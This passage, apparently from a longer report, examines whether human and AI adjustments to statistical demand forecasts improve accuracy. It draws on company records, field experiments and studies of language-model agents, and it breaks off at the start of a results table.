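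An organisation might also ration overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who assigns homeless households to housing and can depart from the standard rule only a fixed number of times. The caseworker should use an override only if it gains more than the expected gain from saving it. Suppose one override is left for two decisions, and each decision has an even chance of offering no gain or a gain that averages 10. Saving the override is worth 5 on average, so the caseworker should use it now only for a gain of more than 5.

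How often the caseworker should override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not its scale. Multiplying every gain by a thousand would multiply the value of waiting by the same amount, so the best decisions would stay the same. But if most gains are modest and a few are enormous, as with broken legs, the caseworker should save overrides for those few. In records from St. Louis, caseworkers overrode most on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, though Pokharel and colleagues caution that staffing and intake schedules could explain this.

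In their model, the caseworker knows the true gain from each override. But a caseworker who misjudges gains and waits for the biggest ones will tend to pick cases where they have overestimated the gain. Rationing overrides therefore limits the number of false alarms but doesn't ensure that the remaining overrides are good.

### Adjustments to quantities

A demand planner also chooses how far to move the forecast, so an override isn't simply right or wrong. Let *d* again be actual sales minus the system forecast, and let *a* be the planner's adjustment. In a single case, the adjustment makes the forecast more accurate if *a* has the same sign as *d* and is less than twice its size.

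This rule also explains the failures of automated adjusters. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes mistakes that an AI system made when adjusting forecasts on data from PJM, an American electricity grid operator. Sometimes it moved a forecast in the wrong direction. At other times the original forecast was almost exact, so *d* was close to zero and nearly any adjustment was too large. In both situations, similar earlier periods had generally supported the adjustment, so one bad result does not prove that the policy was bad, which can only be judged from an average over many cases.

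Squared error is convenient for this. The squared error is *d*² without the adjustment and (*d* − *a*)² with it, which equals *d*² − 2*da* + *a*². Writing E[ ] for the average over many cases, adjusting lowers the average squared error if

2E[*da*] > E[*a*²]

The left side is large when adjustments tend to go in the correct direction, especially when large adjustments coincide with large errors in the system forecast. The right side grows with the size of the adjustments, whether or not they are correct.

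If the planner's adjustments fail this test, the company may still benefit from applying a fraction of each one. The fraction that gives the lowest average squared error is

*k* = E[*da*] / E[*a*²]

Adjusting in full raises the squared error whenever *k* is below one half. In an invented example, a planner raises five forecasts by 10 units each. The average of *da* is 40 and the average of *a*² is 100, so *k* is 0.4, and applying the best fixed fraction would raise each forecast by 4 units instead of 10.

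| Actual minus system forecast (*d*) | Squared error, no adjustment | Squared error, +10 | Squared error, +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +14 | 196 | 16 | 100 |
| +9 | 81 | 1 | 25 |
| +6 | 36 | 16 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | 121 | 25 |
| −8 | 64 | 324 | 144 |
| **Mean** | **75.6** | **95.6** | **59.6** |

The planner improved three of the five forecasts, but the average squared error rose by about a quarter. Being right most of the time isn't enough when the planner also chooses the size of the change. The adjustments still contained useful information, since applying 40% of each one would have cut the statistical forecasts' error by about a fifth. Any fraction below 2*k*, here 80%, would have reduced it.

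Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, estimated multipliers close to *k* from the records of three manufacturers and a retailer. They fitted an equation that predicted actual sales from the system forecast and the adjustment, with a separate weight on each. For the manufacturers, the best weight was 0.45 on upward adjustments and 0.99 on downward ones, so the downward adjustments were almost exactly the right size on average. For the retailer, the weights were 0.27 and 0.62, but these approximate *k* less closely because the best weight on its system forecast was also well below 1. Both weights on upward adjustments are below one half, which suggests that the companies would have had lower squared errors if they had ignored these adjustments, and lower still if they had scaled them down.

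A low *k* can come from a planner who has valuable information but adds too much noise to it. Suppose each adjustment is the sum of a signal, which is the part of *d* that the planner has correctly worked out, and noise, such as the planner's mood or a misleading rumour. If both average zero and the noise is independent of *d*, E[*da*] is the variance of the signal, and E[*a*²] is the variance of the signal plus the variance of the noise. Therefore

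*k* = Var(signal) / (Var(signal) + Var(noise))

and *k* exceeds one half only if the signal's variance exceeds the noise's. If the signal has a standard deviation of 8 units and the noise one of 10, their variances are 64 and 100 and *k* is 0.39. Adjusting in full then raises the average squared error by 36, whereas applying 39% of each adjustment lowers it by 25. If the planner is also too optimistic by *m* units on average, the signal's variance has to exceed the noise's variance plus *m*².

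The part of *d* that nobody could have predicted does not appear in this formula, so erratic sales do not by themselves make adjusting harmful, though they give planners more random movements to react to.

### When the assumptions fail

These results assume that *p*, *h*, *f* and *k* stay at their previously measured values. If exceptions rise from 1% to 20% of cases during a port strike and the reviewer is as accurate as before, the share of overrides that are justified rises from 15% to 82%. A company that banned overrides on the basis of a quiet year would lose them when they were most useful. *k* can also change. Fildes and colleagues suggest that sales data are often so unstable that weights which would have improved past forecasts cannot be estimated in advance. *h* is especially hard to measure when exceptions are rare, because a planner who reviews 500 cases a year will see only about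 five exceptions at a rate of 1%.

The signal-and-noise result also assumes independence, which fails when the planner and the model draw on the same information. Suppose a new customer will add 20 units to sales, and recent orders have already raised the system forecast by 15. The right adjustment is 5, but a planner who hears about the customer from a salesperson may add all 20 and turn an error of 5 into one of 15. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this kind of double counting correlation neglect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, they show that people who treat an AI system's advice as independent of their own evidence can make worse decisions with informative advice than without it.

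Judging whether overrides are worthwhile also requires a rough estimate of how *G* compares with *L*. If a manager knows only that *G* is between 3 and 8 times *L*, the strict reviewer's overrides are worthwhile anywhere in that range. The manager can't tell whether the lenient reviewer's are, because those break even only when *G* is 5.5 times *L*. *L* may be harder to estimate when a reviewer vetoes an AI output, because the veto can leave a patient or an applicant with nothing.

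The person making the override may have different incentives from the organisation. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models workers who can keep their own answer or adopt an AI system's recommendation. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. A worker who only wants to be accurate should follow it whenever they are less than 80% sure of their own answer. But if managers think less of workers who rely on AI, a worker who is 75% sure may reject the recommendation. The worker's *h* and *f* then partly reflect a wish to look competent, so better information about exceptions would not fully correct them.

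Finally, squared error may be a poor measure of harm because it gives great weight to large corrections. Correctly lowering a forecast from 1,000 units to 300 because of a strike removes as much squared error as 4,900 needless 10-unit changes to exact forecasts would add. In absolute error, it offsets only 70 such changes. The choice of measure also matters for the five forecasts in the table, where adding 10 units to each raises their squared error but leaves their total absolute error at 38 units.

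Neither measure reflects the unequal costs of shortages and unsold stock. Suppose the company orders exactly what it forecasts, and each unit it is short costs £3 while each unit left over costs £1. For the five products in the table, using the system forecasts would cost £96, raising each by 4 units would cost £68, and raising each by the full 10 units would cost £46. The 10-unit adjustment, which did worst on squared error, therefore costs the least. But if the company's stock system already adds a margin to every forecast to prevent shortages, the planner's extra units duplicate that margin and may only leave more unsold stock.

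## What company records show about adjustments to demand forecasts

Whether overriding a statistical forecast is worthwhile depends on factors such as how often planners move it in the wrong direction. Researchers can measure these factors well in demand forecasting because companies often record the system forecast, the final forecast and actual sales.

In a 2009 article, Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from a pharmaceutical company, a food company, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at every company except the retailer. Downward adjustments helped much more often than upward ones, and small adjustments often made forecasts less accurate.

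### The four companies' records

A 2006 working paper by Fildes and colleagues breaks the results down further. It covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products, made one month ahead at the manufacturers and one week ahead at the retailer. In that version, planners changed 63% of forecasts at the pharmaceutical company and 61% at the household-products company. In 2007, Fildes and Goodwin reported figures of 91% for the food manufacturer and about 8% for the retailer. Because most of the records come from the retailer, planners changed only 19% of the forecasts overall, which leaves more than 12,000 adjustments to evaluate.

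The working paper excludes every case in which either forecast was zero, on the grounds that the company had probably withdrawn the product. This may remove the clearest broken legs in the data. If a planner learns that the company has stopped selling a product and changes its forecast from 400 to zero, the planner is acting on the kind of objective and decisive fact that Meehl asked for. The remaining adjustments are everyday changes, which planners mostly attributed to promotions, price changes, the weather and stock levels.

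The table gives the working paper's results. The mean is the mean absolute percentage error after trimming 2% of extreme values.

| Forecasts | Mean: naive | Mean: system | Mean: final | Median: naive | Median: system | Median: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% | 25.8% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% | 25.2% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
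| Manufacturers, unchanged | 37.5% | 60.5% | 60.5% | 22.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| Retailer, unchanged | 17.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 12.7% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

Downward adjustments to forecasts reduced both the median and the mean error at the manufacturers and the retailer. Upward adjustments roughly doubled the retailer's error. At the manufacturers, they reduced the median error but increased the mean error.

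The manufacturers' 4,013 increases raised the mean error by 10.5 percentage points, and their 3,392 cuts lowered it by 20.3. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the planners changed, this is the 3.6-point improvement that Fildes and Goodwin reported in 2007. If the manufacturers had allowed only cuts, the improvement over the same 7,405 forecasts would have been about 9 points. Fildes and Goodwin put it at over 20 points, but that is the average for the cuts alone.

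### Why cuts did better than increases

A planner has to pick a forecast that is wrong and then change it by about the right amount. The manufacturers' planners were fairly good at picking. According to the working paper, the system forecasts they raised were typically 9.8% too low, and those they lowered were typically 14.0% too high. They were much better at choosing the size of a cut than the size of an increase. After a cut, the typical forecast was only 2.2% too low. After an increase, it was 9.4% too high, so the planners had replaced an underestimate with an overestimate of about the same size.

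The retailer's planners also chose well when they lowered forecasts. But the system forecasts they raised had no typical bias before the increase, and were 39.2% too high after it.

Fildes and colleagues also sorted the adjustments by what went wrong with them:

| Adjustments | Right direction, too small | Right direction, too large | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' increases | 33.6% | 32.0% | 34.4% |
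| Manufacturers' cuts | 46.5% | 25.2% | 28.3% |
| Retailer's increases | 17.0% | 32.4% | 50.6% |
| Retailer's cuts | 46.3% | 33.2% | 20.5% |

Their main explanation is optimism. Planners hear about promotions from the marketing staff who designed them, and come to share their hopes. Optimistic planners raise forecasts too often and too far, and lower them too little when bad news arrives. But a cut in the right direction that is too small always reduces the error, so optimism does much less damage to cuts than to increases.

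In the period after an adjustment in the wrong direction, a third of the manufacturers' adjustments were wrong again, and for increases the share was 43.3%. These repeated errors count against the explanation that planners predicted the right event but expected it too early, for example when a promotion took a month to raise sales. If that were the cause, one wrong adjustment would rarely be followed by another.

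Planners also raise forecasts because of targets and stock decisions. The pharmaceutical company preferred forecasts that were too high to ones that were too low. The retailer's planners mixed stock planning into their forecasts, so the retailer's upward adjustments are poor evidence of how well they could predict sales.

Another reason is that a forecast can't go below zero, so a planner can cut it by at most 100% but can raise it by any amount. If the system forecast is 100 and sales turn out to be 50 or less, no cut can make the error larger, because even a forecast of zero misses by no more than the original did. Any increase would make the error larger, with no upper limit. The manufacturers' average increase was 57.5% of the system forecast and their average cut was 21.7%, though the medians, 20.2% and 13.8%, were closer together.

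A cut can also help cause the low sales it predicts. If a planner lowers a forecast from 1,000 units to 700 and the factory makes only 700, the company may run out of stock. Its sales records will then make the cut look accurate, even if customers would have bought more. Spare stock limits this effect.

### Did the manufacturers' increases help?

The manufacturers' increases lowered the median error from 20.2% to 17.6% but raised the mean from 29.1% to 39.6%. Part of the reason is that the harmful increases changed the error much more than the helpful ones did. According to the working paper, increases that were too small improved the error by an average of 16 points, while those in the wrong direction worsened it by an average of 44. The median for the wrong-direction increases was only 22 points, so a minority of them must have worsened the error by far more and pulled up the mean.

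Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, show that the percentage error itself is also biased against increases. Suppose the system forecast is 100 units and the planner raises it to 150. If sales are 150, the change removes 50 units of error, and if sales are 50, it adds 50. The two results cancel out in units, but in percentages the first is an improvement of 33 points and the second a deterioration of 100, because 50 units is a larger percentage of low sales than of high sales. The distortion is reversed for cuts. Lowering the forecast from 100 to 50 improves the percentage error by 100 points if sales are 50 and worsens it by only 33 if they are 150.

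Davydenko and Fildes tested how much this matters on a longer run of data from one of the four companies, a maker of household and personal care products. Its planners had changed 4,779 of 6,882 forecasts, and 71% of the changes were increases. For each product, Davydenko and Fildes divided the average error in units of the final forecasts by that of the system forecasts. A ratio of 0.9 means the planners reduced the error by 10%.

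They then combined the products' ratios with a geometric mean, giving more weight to products with more forecasts. An ordinary mean would be biased against the planners. If planners halved the error on one product and doubled it on another, the ratios would be 0.5 and 2, and the ordinary mean would be 1.25, making the planners look harmful overall. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.5 × 2, which is 1, so the two results cancel.

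| Adjustments | Trimmed mean percentage error | Median percentage error | Change in error in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increases | 31.0% → 40.6% | 25.5% → 20.7% | 4% lower |
| Cuts | 48.7% → 30.1% | 23.9% → 17.3% | 29% lower |
| All | 34.5% → 37.2% | 25.0% → 20.0% | 10% lower |

On the unit measure, increases improved forecasts slightly and cuts improved them a great deal. The gain from increases is too small to rely on, since other measures in the same paper show no change or a slight deterioration. In the working paper, increases had looked clearly harmful because they raised the mean error by a statistically significant amount. But according to Davydenko and Fildes, the published 2009 article concluded that increases made no significant difference. Together, these results suggest that the manufacturers' increases had little overall effect on accuracy and their cuts were worth making.

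The same distortion may have influenced one of the least favourable results on adjustments. *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010) examines a pharmaceutical company whose local experts in 35 countries could adjust a model's forecasts. It concludes that the experts were at best as accurate as the model and more often less accurate. Davydenko and Fildes object that the paper squares the percentage errors before averaging them, which further increases the effect of extreme values and low sales.

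Their objection doesn't rule out Franses and Legerstee's explanation that the experts put too much weight on their own contribution. Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts*, found that reducing the weight on the adjustment made the experts' forecasts more accurate. The best weights for the four companies' increases were also well below 1, which supports the same explanation.

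### Large and small adjustments

Fildes and colleagues split each group of adjustments at its median size, measured as a share of the system forecast, and counted how many went in the right direction. At the manufacturers, 74% of large increases and 55% of small ones did, as did 79% of large cuts and 63% of small ones. At the retailer, only 36% of small increases went in the right direction.

Fildes and Goodwin think planners tend to make large changes to a forecast only when they have reliable information, because a planner who doubles a forecast and is wrong may have to explain it to senior managers. Small changes are more often tweaks, or hedges by planners who have heard something but don't trust it. If so, an adjustment's size is a rough sign of how reliable the planner's information was.

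The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody had properly recorded what the planners knew. The systems at three of the four companies let planners note their reasons, but the planners did this too inconsistently for the notes to help them explain their past adjustments to the researchers.

Large adjustments could also do well even when the planner knows nothing beyond the sales history. If a forecast is 400 units too high, any cut of less than 800 will improve it, but if it is 5 units too high, almost any change will make it worse. A planner who sees that a forecast looks absurd will therefore make a large change and usually improve it.

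Planners could give too much weight even to good information. In the working paper, larger adjustments were more likely to go in the right direction, but they also tended to leave the final forecast further above sales.

Banning small adjustments didn't work when Fildes and colleagues tested it on held-out data. Blocking the smallest half of the adjustments raised the mean error on forecasts that the manufacturers had lowered from 29.8% to 36.0%, because it also blocked many small cuts that had been right.

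*What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) appears to contradict the finding on size. It used 25 months of data from the pharmaceutical company with experts in 35 countries. About 50 experts received the model's forecasts from head office in the Netherlands and departed from them about 90% of the time. Across 194 combinations of country and product category, the experts' average error was smaller where their forecasts were, on average, closer to the model's.

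The two findings can both be true. Franses and Legerstee measured the size of the experts' errors, not whether the experts had improved on the model. Products that are hard to forecast would probably produce both large errors and large disagreements between expert and model. Franses and Legerstee also compared averages across countries and categories, while Fildes and colleagues compared individual adjustments. An expert who departs from the model by 90% every month may be a poor forecaster, even though a cautious expert's one large change of the year is usually right.

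In a survey that Franses and Legerstee describe, 22 of 42 experts said that they ignored the model and made their own forecasts instead of adjusting the model's. Their forecasts tended to differ from the model's by large amounts, month after month, and were more often higher.

### What planners were responding to

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) has the largest collection of evidence, with about 147,000 forecasts pooled from six studies and analysed the same way. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the SKUs. Increases were again more likely to do harm, while cuts usually helped, especially large ones.

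If planners adjusted forecasts at random, about half of their changes would go in the wrong direction and some of the others would overshoot, so fewer than half would help. Just over half did help, so the planners seem to have had some useful information, but they seem to have achieved little for the hours they spent on reviews. A count of products also doesn't show how large the gains and losses were.

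Results varied considerably between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the analysis, give a range of 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in forecast value added, which presumably means the share of products that gained. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular company should expect.

The pooled analysis also found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. This counts against the broken-leg defence more directly than any average error does, because the defence depends on planners having such information and acting on it. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets conclude that planners appeared to respond to cues that were irrelevant or had less diagnostic value. The adjusted forecasts did improve when the researchers applied a procedure to remove bias from them.

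Researchers can seldom find out what a planner knew about a product several years ago, so they have to infer it from the forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets asked, among other things, whether a larger adjustment indicates that the planner had more substantial information. The success of large cuts suggests that it sometimes does. But as with the four companies, a planner can also make a successful large cut by noticing that a forecast is obviously too high.

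Franses and Legerstee (2009), in *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts*, found that adjustments were largely predictable. The forecaster's own earlier adjustment had about three times as much weight in predicting the next one as the model's past errors did. If planners changed forecasts only when they learned of rare facts outside the model, such as a broken leg, past data would be little help in predicting when they would do so or by how much.

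Planners gave much more weight to their earlier adjustments than to the model's errors, which looks more like habit than an attempt to correct the model. A planner could have a good reason to make the same change every month, for example if the model always forecast too little, but that planner would presumably be guided mainly by the model's errors.

Planners at the four companies paid most attention to the latest movement in sales and often treated the change between the last two periods as the trend. The latest sales and forecast error may contain useful information, but the model already has the sales history, so a planner who reacts to them risks counting the same evidence twice.

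Fildes and colleagues tested whether planners at the four companies had made good use of the figures available when they made a forecast. If they had, those figures would not have helped to predict the forecast's error. The test used the system forecast and the sales and errors of the previous two periods. At the manufacturers, these explained between 8% and 25% of the variation in the final forecasts' errors. For the retailer's upward adjustments, they explained about three-quarters, as one would expect if its planners kept adding extra stock to their forecasts.

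### Planners' choices and poor system forecasts

All these results come from forecasts that planners chose to change, so they don't show how well the planners would have done on the others. Comparisons of increases with cuts, or of large changes with small ones, also involve different products in different months.

The manufacturers' planners changed most of their forecasts but still missed some exceptions. The forecasts they left alone had a median error of only 13.6% but a mean error of 60.5%, so a few must have been very far off. The naive forecast's mean error for the same group was 37.5%. In some of these cases, therefore, last month's sales probably already showed a change that nobody acted on.

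A more serious problem is that some of the system forecasts were poor. Planners tend to change forecasts that look wrong, and a forecast may look wrong because the company chose a bad model or set it up badly. A planner who corrects such a forecast makes it more accurate without having any private information. This appears in the records as a successful override, although a better model would have made it unnecessary.

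When the retailer's planners lowered the software's forecasts, the mean error fell from 40.9% to 28.5%. The naive forecast, which repeats the previous week's sales, had a mean error of 24.5%, so the retailer would have done better to use that instead. The naive forecast also beat the software's forecasts for the products whose forecasts the planners raised or left alone.

The system forecasts at the food manufacturer also compared badly with the naive forecasts, and its planners changed about nine in ten of the system's forecasts. Fildes and colleagues blame the poor forecasts on how the companies used their software, since the methods were far from best practice and nobody had tuned them to the companies' data.

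Another result fits this explanation. When planners moved a forecast in the direction that sales had just moved, they reduced the median error by 6.1 percentage points after a rise and 12.1 after a fall. Adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suspect that the event behind the adjustment had already begun to affect sales. But exponential smoothing is slow to follow a sudden change if it gives too little weight to recent sales, so the planners may instead have been correcting for that delay.

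Poor models don't fully explain why the adjustments helped, however. When the manufacturers' planners lowered the forecasts, the mean error fell to 26.6%, far below the naive forecast's 41.4%, so they must have done more than copy the latest sales.

In a more direct test in the working paper, Fildes and colleagues added the last period's sales and error to the equation that had predicted sales from only the system forecast and the adjustment. If planners had adjusted forecasts only to reflect the latest sales, the weight on their adjustments should have fallen to about zero.

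| Adjustments | Weight without past sales and error | Weight with past sales and error |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' increases | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Manufacturers' cuts | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Retailer's increases | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Retailer's cuts | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The weight on the retailer's cuts fell by 40%, so much of the information they had seemed to add was already in the previous week's sales. The new equation also put more weight on the retailer's past sales than on its system forecast, another sign of a poor model. The manufacturers' adjustments kept most of their weight, so their planners did have information that was in neither the system forecast nor the latest sales.

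Some of that information could still have gone into a model. For example, the latest month's sales don't show that a product sells twice as much every December or that a promotion is scheduled for June, but a model can include both. Franses and Legerstee (2013), in *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit*, found that including experts' past judgments in a model can also help when the model performs poorly. The manufacturers' planners were competing with simple methods that used only past sales, so their records can't show how much they would have added to a machine-learning forecast that already included promotions, prices and the weather.

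## Private information when the forecast comes from machine learning

A machine-learning model can use the weather, holidays, prices and promotions, which cover most of the reasons that the manufacturers' planners gave for changing forecasts. If a supermarket's model already includes Saturday's expected temperature and the discount on strawberries, a planner who raises the forecast because of the heat and the discount has no private information.

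### Extra facts, better readings and earlier notice

A planner can still beat such a model in three ways, which people often confuse. The planner may have a fact the model lacks, such as a road closure outside one store. The planner may also interpret the same facts better, for example by realising that a hot bank holiday will empty a city-centre shop because its customers will go to the beach. Or the planner may notice sooner that conditions have changed, for example by suspecting after two bad days that a new rival is taking customers, while the model still treats those days as noise.

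Only the extra fact is private information. Other people can check it, and the company may be able to add it to the model. A claim to read the weather better than a model fitted to thousands of past days is more like the clinician's claim about Jones, and only a record of successes can support it. Earlier notice helps only until the model has the same information.

People may not be good at reading sales data or noticing changes in it. *Human judgment*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, explains that people easily see trends in random series but tend to assume that real trends will fade. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, cite research in which people responded mainly to the latest signal and too little to the kind of system that produced it.

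Suppose an ice cream and a brand of nappies both sell 20% more than forecast this week. Ice cream sales vary a lot every summer, so the surprise means little, but nappy sales hardly vary, so something has probably changed. A planner who raises both forecasts by 10% overreacts to the ice cream and may underreact to the nappies. A model fitted to each product's own history can allow for this difference in variability.

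Planners can interpret a change in sales more reliably when they know its cause. If a planner has seen the rival's shop open across the road, two days of poor sales are much stronger evidence that customers have left. Most of the planner's advantage then comes from knowing about the shop, and less from earlier notice of the drop in sales.

### Thirty million supermarket forecasts

The largest study of planners working with such a model is *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022). It uses 30 million forecasts that an AI provider's system made for a large European retailer in 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. On average, the planners' adjustments did not make the forecasts more accurate.

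*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked, adds that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, or roughly 1.5 million, and that half of the changes were improvements. These planners were much more selective than the manufacturers' planners, who changed most of their forecasts, but their changes were still about as likely to do harm as good.

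One reason is that planners often chose which forecasts to adjust by features that the model could already use. Price, freshness and discounts were among the main factors in whether they adjusted a forecast. For example, they focused more on very expensive products. This makes sense when time is limited if errors on those products cost more, but a high price is not evidence that a forecast is wrong.

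Planners also overcompensated for weather and discounts that the system had already taken into account. A planner who sees only a forecast of 140 bottles of lemonade can't tell that the model has added 40 for Saturday's heat, and may add another 40. Showing the forecast as "100, plus 40 for the heat" might prevent this double counting. The researchers recommend that retailers and AI providers talk more, so that planners understand how the system makes its forecasts.

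Increases and cuts also differed, as they had in earlier research. Large increases, such as doubling the forecast, were more common than large cuts but often inaccurate, while large cuts were generally more accurate. KLU quotes Hoberg attributing this to optimism, which apparently persists even with a better model.

Some adjustments did much better than average. Hoberg says that planners sometimes know about local events or competitors' actions that the system can't take into account, and that this knowledge raises their chance of improving a forecast to more than 70%. If a quarter of the adjustments succeeded 70% of the time and the rest 43% of the time, the overall success rate would be about 50%. An average near 50% could therefore include many useful overrides.

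The study's data covered products, weather and holidays but apparently not what planners had heard, so Hoberg may be inferring what they knew from the kinds of adjustment that succeeded. If so, the same uncertainty remains as in the older company records, which gave only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the algorithm lacked.

### Are people needed most when uncertainty is greatest?

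It seems natural to rely on people when a model has little data to learn from. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Pair People and AI for Better Product Demand Forecasting* points out that fashion, beauty and high-tech products have short lives and little or no sales history, whereas furniture and basic household appliances have plenty of history and need adjusting less often. On this view, a company should assign its planners to new products and let the model forecast the old ones.

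Revilla and colleagues tested how human involvement affected both kinds of product in a field experiment. A multinational consumer-goods company was forecasting how much one of China's largest online retailers would need of 1,888 SKUs. The researchers assigned each SKU at random to one of three arrangements and kept it there for 50 weeks:

- For 873 SKUs, the model produced the forecast without human intervention.
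- For 746 SKUs, forecasters could intervene in two of the six steps of the process. In one, they reviewed how demand was divided among customers and regions, and in the other, they balanced the company's own forecast against the retailer's.
- For 269 SKUs, forecasters took part in all six steps, from checking the data to releasing the final numbers.

The model combined a neural network with a standard statistical method. Its inputs included past demand, the retailer's demand signals and scheduled promotions. The 15 forecasters, each with more than four years' experience, could also ask colleagues about changes in marketing, new factory equipment or another important customer who might get priority for scarce stock.

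Revilla and colleagues classed a product as highly uncertain if it had been on the market for less than six months. The table gives their estimates of the average error.

| Products and forecast horizon | Model alone | People in two steps | People in all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
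| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |

Full human involvement halved the error of forecasts made 13 weeks ahead for established products, but more than doubled the error for new products at both two and 13 weeks. For established products two weeks ahead, involving people in only two steps worked best.

Revilla and colleagues think that forecasters of established products could use their experience of how such products usually sell, and that recent noise distracted them less over longer horizons. Talking with coworkers may also have helped. For example, if a factory plans to switch production to another site in ten weeks, sales data will not reflect the change in time for a 13-week forecast.

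When a product was new, the forecasters also had little history to learn from. An uncertain forecast leaves plenty of room for improvement, but forecasters still need information to improve it. A new product can weaken a planner's signal and make the planner's adjustments noisier.

This is good evidence against automatically assigning people to the newest products. It is weaker evidence against relying on people when uncertainty is high, because a product's age is a poor measure of uncertainty. Thirteen weeks ahead, the model's error was 159% for established products and 105% for new ones. If uncertainty is measured by the model's error, then at that horizon people helped most with the more uncertain products, the established ones.

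Random assignment gives the experiment an important advantage over company records, in which planners choose which forecasts to change. But the researchers analysed only the final week, in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the results might have differed in an ordinary spring. About 27% of the products were new, so only about 70 new products would have had full human involvement if random assignment spread them evenly.

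The description of the 13-week measure is also confusing, because part of it suggests a forecast divided by actual sales, for which a perfect score would be 100%, not zero. Going by the averages in the table, full involvement would still be best for established products and worst for new ones.

The experiment also didn't test the broken-leg defence directly. The defence is about people who leave most forecasts alone and change a few for good reasons. The experiment compared different amounts of involvement, and forecasters who had to take part in all six steps could make changes at each one.

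### How planners react to an AI system's mistakes

Planners may react differently to a system's errors when they believe its forecasts come from AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, using two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one.

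People generally lowered forecasts from a system that had been forecasting too high and raised those from one that had been forecasting too low. But they reacted more strongly to poor performance from an AI system than from a traditional model. McKinley and Aloysius attribute this to disappointment, because people expect more from AI. As the algorithm improved, users made smaller adjustments.

In their journal article, McKinley, Brau and Aloysius report that the type of algorithm had no significant effect of its own in the laboratory. At the retailer, however, users made significantly larger adjustments to the AI system's forecasts. The retailer's two systems differed in more than name, and its staff were still getting used to new software, so the field data alone can't show how much of the difference came from the AI label. The laboratory experiments are better evidence of the label's effect.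 The stronger reaction to poor performance appeared in both settings.

A larger adjustment after a mistake makes sense if the system keeps making the same mistake. But suppose an AI system and a traditional model have each missed by 200 units on the same product, with similar records before that. Disappointment in the AI system doesn't give the planner private information about next month's sales, so the miss justifies about the same adjustment to both forecasts unless the planner has reason to think the AI system's errors are more likely to persist.

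Planners made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved, which is more encouraging because it suggests that they can recognise when a system needs less correction. This pattern doesn't show that they adjusted the right forecasts. A planner who halves every adjustment does less damage with the bad ones but also loses part of the benefit of the good ones.

Managers who approve adjustments may not catch the errors in them. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) ran experiments in which a supervisor chose between an AI forecast and a planner's revision of it. Supervisors were too optimistic about the revisions even after the researchers told them how likely adjustments were to improve a forecast.

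Aloysius advises planners to adjust the forecast only when they know about a special event that is missing from the system's data, such as a supplier's strike, bad weather or a competitor's supply problems. The principle is sound, but weather is a risky example because the European retailer's planners overcompensated for weather that was already in the forecast. Planners need to know what data the system uses before deciding that something is missing.

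### Language-model agents as adjusters

Software can now make some of these adjustments. *Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2023) compared 123 people with five language models on retail forecasts. ChatGPT-4 and Bing were about as accurate as the people, and the other three models were less accurate. Both people and models made larger errors during promotions. Those models are now several generations old, and the researchers gave them no feedback on their accuracy.

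The agent in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, from researchers at the travel company Trip.com, adjusts forecasts much like a planner with good records. It starts with a forecast from TimesFM, a general-purpose model that other researchers had already trained on many series. The agent looks up holidays, past sales and notes on its own earlier adjustments. It can multiply the forecast for a range of dates, add to it, cap it, or replace the figures for particular days.

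The software keeps the system forecast and the final forecast in separate columns and prevents the agent from changing the original or editing past sales. The agent has to record its evidence and confidence for each adjustment. The agent is also instructed to check whether the system forecast already reflects an event, and to make no change if it does. The European retailer's planners often failed to make this check.

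The researchers tested the agent on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route, which fall sharply during the Spring Festival. The TimesFM forecast for the 2026 holiday stayed near normal levels. The agent found the matching days in 2025, when sales were about 63% below the current system forecast, and used the 2025 figures as its new forecast. Its mean percentage error over the holiday was 33%, compared with 263% for TimesFM and 156% for Prophet, a forecasting program that the researchers had fitted to the route's past sales and holiday dates.

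In a longer test, the agent forecast 126 days, including four public holidays. The paper gives the average error for each holiday and for the whole period, so one can calculate the error on the other days. The units are arbitrary because the company rescaled its sales figures.

| Days | TimesFM | Prophet | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
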